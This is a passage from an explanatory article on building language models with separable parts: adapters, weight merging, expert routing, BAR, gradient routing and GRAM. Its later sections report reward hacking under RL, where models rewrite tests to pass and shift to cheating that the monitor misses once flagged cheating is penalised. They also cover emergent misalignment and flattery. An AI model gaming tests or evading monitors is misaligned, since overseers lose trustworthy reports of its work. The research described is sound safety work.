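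A changing judge also makes ablations harder. A developer who changes the SFT data can hold a frozen reward model fixed by reusing one file. But if the judge learns during RL, the developer would have to save every version of it from the original run and use each one at the same step of the new run.

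## Can models be built so that their parts stay separate?

A frozen judge has its own file, but most of what a language model learns does not, because every training stage changes the same weights. Several research groups have tried to change this by giving each skill or dataset its own weights. Those weights are a separate artefact by design, but only experiments can show whether a developer can replace them without retraining the rest, and whether the replacement has the same effect whatever else the model contains.

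### Adapters and weight differences

Adapters, such as LoRA's low-rank corrections, keep what a model learns in fine-tuning separate from its original weights, which stay frozen. A developer can store an adapter in its own file, change it easily, attach it to a copy of the base model, and remove it to restore the original exactly.

It can still affect every topic, because every prompt passes through the layers it corrects. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

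Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023, treats full fine-tuning in a similar way. The developer subtracts the original weights $\theta_0$ from the weights $\theta_i$ of each fine-tuned model, then adds a multiple of each difference back to the original:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

A positive $\lambda_i$ adds what the model learned in run $i$, and a negative one subtracts it. Averaging the weights of $n$ fine-tuned models is the special case where every $\lambda_i$ is $1/n$.

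The weights add up in this formula, but the resulting behaviour may not. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's score on some test. Expanding $f$ around $\theta_0$ to second order gives the interaction between two weight differences:

$$f(\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2) - f(\theta_0+\tau_1) - f(\theta_0+\tau_2) + f(\theta_0) \;\approx\; \tau_1^{\top} H\, \tau_2$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. If both differences grow tenfold, the interaction grows about a hundredfold, as long as the approximation holds. Merging should therefore work best for models that have moved only a little from their common starting point.

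*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. The team trained separate 7-billion-parameter models for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then averaged their weights. With post-training alone, the merged model scored 36.9 overall, up from 31.3 for the starting model. When the team added mid-training, the merged model scored 6.5 and barely functioned. They suspect that mid-training had moved the models too far apart. Differences in training data probably matter too, since averaging Olmo 3's two 32B mid-training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, improved its performance in mathematics.

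### Experts and a router

Instead of merging the weights of different models, a developer can keep them side by side. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several feedforward networks, called experts, and a small router that decides how much each one contributes. For an internal state $h$, the layer computes

$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_i p_i(h)\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $p_i(h)$ is the weight the router gives it. Replacing expert $j$ changes the output by $p_j(h)\,[E_j^{\text{new}}(h) - E_j^{\text{old}}(h)]$. If the router gives a code expert 2% of the weight on a letter of complaint, a new code expert has little direct effect on that letter.

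Experts correspond to subjects only if training encourages it. In standard models, they tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) encouraged specialisation by subject without labelling any data by subject. It restricted all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, so documents on similar subjects came to use similar experts. In a model with 128 experts and 14 billion parameters, keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts for a subject lowered scores on knowledge tests by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for a standard model. A subset of experts is therefore sufficient for a subject, but the other experts may also contain knowledge of it, so deleting the subset might not remove the subject.

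Other designs assign the subjects in advance. Branch-Train-MiX, from 2024, trains copies of a model on different domains, combines them into a mixture-of-experts model with a trained router, and then trains the whole model further. That last step updates the experts jointly, so they don't stay separate. FlexOlmo, from 2025, keeps the original model as one expert and freezes the layers that all experts share, so each new expert learns to work with the same frozen weights.

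In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner trained an expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and averaged 47.8 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 38.8 for a version whose experts were not trained to coordinate. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly with the same computing power, but on half the data, scored slightly lower than the combined model, at 46.3. Joint training on all the data, with twice the computing power, scored higher, at 51.5.

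### How BAR adds one domain at a time

FlexOlmo's experts went through pretraining only. Morrison and colleagues extended the idea to post-training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Olmo 2 that had already been through SFT and RL, and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

Each domain had its own model with two experts. The anchor expert is a frozen copy of the original model's feedforward weights, meant to preserve what the model could already do. The other expert starts from the pretrained weights and learns the new domain. The mathematics and code experts went through mid-training, SFT and RL with rewards from programs that check answers. The tool-use and safety experts had only SFT.

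The team then combined the four domain experts and one anchor into a single model. They averaged the versions of any shared layers, such as attention, that training had changed. Finally, they trained only the router, using 5% of the SFT data, drawn from all the domains.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
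| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Retraining on all domains, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Retraining on all domains, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |

The overall score also includes knowledge and reasoning, which changed little in BAR. Full retraining, the fairer comparison, beat BAR by 1.4 points overall and by almost 10 points in code. BAR beat retraining without mid-training by 1.3 points, but its mathematics and code experts had mid-training, so that lead isn't evidence that separation helps. BAR also takes more computing power to run, because it uses all five experts for every token, while the retrained models have no extra experts. With only two experts active, BAR's overall score fell to 38.8.

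BAR's main advantage is that later changes require less training. A developer who adds four domains one at a time, retraining on every domain each time, needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 rounds of domain training. BAR needs four, though each round takes somewhat more compute because it trains a model with two experts.

### What changed when the team replaced one expert

Morrison and colleagues tested this advantage. They replaced a code expert with one trained with newer data and RL, left the other experts unchanged, and measured every category again. They did the same with a mathematics expert after adding RL to its training. The table gives the change in the combined model's scores.

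| New expert | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −0.4 | +16.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics | +13.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

This is close to separation in effect. The largest side effect, a gain of 1.9 points in chat, may be noise, since the team lists two scores for the finished model on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, that differ by 1.8 points.

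The size of the main effect depended on the other experts. When tested with only the anchor, the new code expert scored 20.7 points higher than the old one. Its gain in the combined model was 4.2 points smaller, an interaction of −4.2 points. The interaction for mathematics was −0.9 points. A developer who tested each expert with only the anchor would have predicted the direction of both changes correctly but overestimated their size, though only slightly for mathematics.

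Adding experts had larger side effects than replacing them. The chat score fell from 48.9 in the initial model to 43.4 when the team added the mathematics expert, then to 38.5 when it added the code expert, and it never recovered. Retraining also lowered the chat score, but only by about 5 points. The mathematics average stayed almost level as the team added the code, tool-use and safety experts, but only because its two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. GSM8K rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while MATH fell from 40.0 to 31.6. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the experts do not interfere with each other, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

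### Where the experts could not be kept apart

The team first tried freezing all the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does. This failed for tool use, which relies on new special tokens that mark function calls. The layers that read and write tokens are shared, so the frozen model could not learn these tokens and scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool-use training. Unfreezing those layers raised the score to 46.4. In mathematics, freezing the shared layers stopped RL from increasing the reward.

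BAR therefore unfreezes more of the model at each stage. Mid-training changes only the new expert, SFT also changes the layers that handle tokens, and RL changes everything except the anchor. Each expert that has been through RL then has its own version of the shared layers. Averaging these versions worked well here, but adding a new mathematics expert also slightly changes the weights that the code expert uses.

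The experts also share training data. SFT on mathematics data alone cut the chat score from 48.9 to 15.7, so the team mixed general SFT data into every expert's training. A flaw in that general data would affect all four experts, and replacing one expert would not remove it. Upgrading the anchor also requires retraining all four.

A BAR expert is fairly separate in the first two senses, because it is mostly its own artefact and a developer can replace it by training one expert and a router. It is only approximately separate in effect, though more so when it replaces an existing expert than when it is added as a new one.

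### Sending updates to chosen weights

BAR controls where a skill is stored by training each expert in its own run. Gradient routing does this within a single run by applying different masks to the gradients for different data (*Gradient Routing*, 2024). In its simplest form, the developer divides the weights into a shared part and a removable part, and text about virology, say, updates only the removable part. After training, the developer sets that part to zero, which should remove most of what the model learned about virology.

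Selective gradient masking, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, is a refined version. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In every layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward units. Three rules governed training:

- On text labelled as biology, the model used all its weights to predict, but only the removable ones changed.
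- On a tenth of the other text, the removable weights were set to zero, so that the model learned to work without them.
- On the remaining text, training was normal and updated everything.

At any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than models trained on filtered data, even when a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Bringing its biology knowledge back to the level of an unfiltered model took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strictly filtered model. After unlearning with RMU, 13 million tokens were enough. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

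As with filtering, Shilov and colleagues expect the protection to fail when an attacker supplies the missing information in the prompt.

### Why mislabelled data do less damage

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from a missed document can still go to the removable weights, an effect called absorption.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights and scores a biology answer as $s = w_f h_f + w_r h_r$, where $w_f$ is removable, $w_r$ is shared, and $h_f$ and $h_r$ measure how strongly the text activates each one. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its activation, so the two weights contribute to the change in $s$ in the ratio $h_f^2 : h_r^2$. If labelled examples have made $h_f$ three times as large as $h_r$, the removable weight makes 90% of any further correction. If those examples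 have also removed nine tenths of the error, the shared weight supplies only 1% of the full correction.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, all 144 million unlabelled tokens would have contributed to the model's Spanish. The share that leaked into the remaining weights was smaller in larger models, across sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters.

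The loss in performance was larger in this experiment. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model was only as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. A developer with very accurate labels might therefore prefer the filter.

### One model with several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes the successor to selective gradient masking, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds one small module per sensitive subject to each layer, so a vetted virology laboratory could use a version with the virology module while everyone else gets one without it.

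They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Virology text always updated the virology module and updated the shared weights half the time. Stricter isolation would have let them remove more of the subject, but the model would also have learned it less well.

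Each result is a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to match the tested model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good as one trained on everything, so lower is better on removed subjects. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. When half the data had no labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters.

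Filtering takes five training runs to produce five versions of a model, while GRAM takes one. GRAM's modules also combined well. Virology performance stayed the same when all four modules were on, although the model had never trained in that configuration. Adding four LoRA adapters together lowered performance on every subject, as we would expect from the interaction formula when changes are learned separately.

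Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied the idea to single documents. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 neurons were always active, and each article also activated its own random set of 100 from a pool of 8,000. Two articles therefore share only one or two of these extra neurons on average. Facts found in only one article collect in that article's extra neurons, because few other articles disturb them there, while facts found in many articles collect in the neurons that are always active.

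When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost the facts found only in the first article and kept those that also appeared in others. The result closely matched that of retraining without the article. Data attribution could take much less computation in a model built this way, since an investigator could test a document's effect by switching off its neurons. The test would miss anything the shared neurons had learned from the document.

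### From a few billion parameters to a frontier model

Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective with size as measured by the compute ratio, which compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. They point out that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The two largest sizes had one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model gave an anomalous result on the subject it was meant to keep.

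Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 600 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Its abilities also depend on each other far more than virology and Lisp do, so it would be hard to confine the model's hacking skill to a module without including some of its understanding of programs. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible for such skills. They also do not know whether instruction tuning or RL would blur the boundary between modules. BAR's results with frozen layers suggest that it could, since post-training had to change weights that every expert used. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

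Developers of larger models train specialists separately but then combine them into one set of weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters, each with its own SFT and RL. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. Both teams distil the specialists into one student model, using each specialist as the teacher for its own subject. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that distillation works less well when the student and the specialist favour different next tokens.

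The specialists are separate models until that last step, so a team can improve one without touching the others. The released model has no separate parts to remove or replace, so changing one skill means repeating the distillation. The student could also pick up a specialist's faults, as students picked up animal preferences from their teachers' probabilities. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) adds that specialists may forget skills outside their subject.

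### Can a trait be confined like a subject?

Text about virology is fairly easy to label, but a trait such as dishonesty can appear in text on any subject, so dividing experts by subject will not confine it to one expert. BAR's safety scores show this. Before the team added the safety expert, the combined model scored 74.9, up from 51.3 for the initial model. Much of that gain probably came from the general SFT data mixed into every expert's training. A mathematics expert scored 72.7 on safety when trained with that data and 43.2 when trained without it.

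Some evidence suggests that harmful traits nevertheless depend on a limited set of weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers found the weights involved in misconduct after fine-tuning on one harmful subject and removed them before fine-tuning on another. This often reduced emergent misalignment from the second subject as well. However, blocking such a mechanism may only divert the learning to other parts of the model. The penalties in *BLOCK-EM* cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but it returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers.

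Gradient routing lets a model learn unwanted behaviour but directs that learning into a part of the model that can be removed. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied it to reward hacking. They added two sets of neurons, one of them removable, to a frozen Qwen3-8B and trained the added neurons with RL on number puzzles, where the model could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor detected one kind of cheating and missed two others. Only the removable set learned from rollouts the monitor flagged, while both sets learned from the rest. The monitor never affected the reward, so RL did not favour cheating that the monitor would miss.

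Penalising flagged rollouts, the usual remedy, stopped the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised, but the model then learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With routing, the full model cheated on up to 38% of attempts, but after the team deleted the removable neurons, it almost never cheated in any way. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before RL. A control with the same neurons but no routing still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so routing caused the reduction. The result holds across eight random seeds.

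The undetected kinds of cheating never became common in this run, probably because the model was already earning the reward through the detected kind. It is therefore still unclear whether absorption works for behaviour as it does for facts. In exploratory tests on small models, Ward and colleagues did not find the clear split in gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish.

Ward and colleagues also used routing to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30%. If routing had only removed what the bad examples taught, the rate should also have been about 30%, so routing must have changed something else too. Ward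 and colleagues note that a developer may not want a model to ignore such an instruction. The experiment used one training run per method, and the models trained with most methods rarely cheated without the prompt.

Deleting the removable neurons can also remove useful skills. Rollouts that the monitor does not flag update both sets of neurons, so some of what the model learns about the real task can end up in the deleted set. To limit this, the team trained the model on other problems with the removable neurons switched off. Without this extra training, performance on the task fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments. The method can also fail if the policy cheats on every attempt, because it then produces no honest solutions to reinforce.

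Cheating on a test is a relatively favourable case for routing, because a program can recognise at least some examples during training. Flattery is harder, because a monitor would need to recognise some flattering answers without also flagging answers that are merely kind. Nobody at OpenAI was labelling mentions of goblins while the Nerdy reward was making them more common, so there would have been no labelled examples to route.
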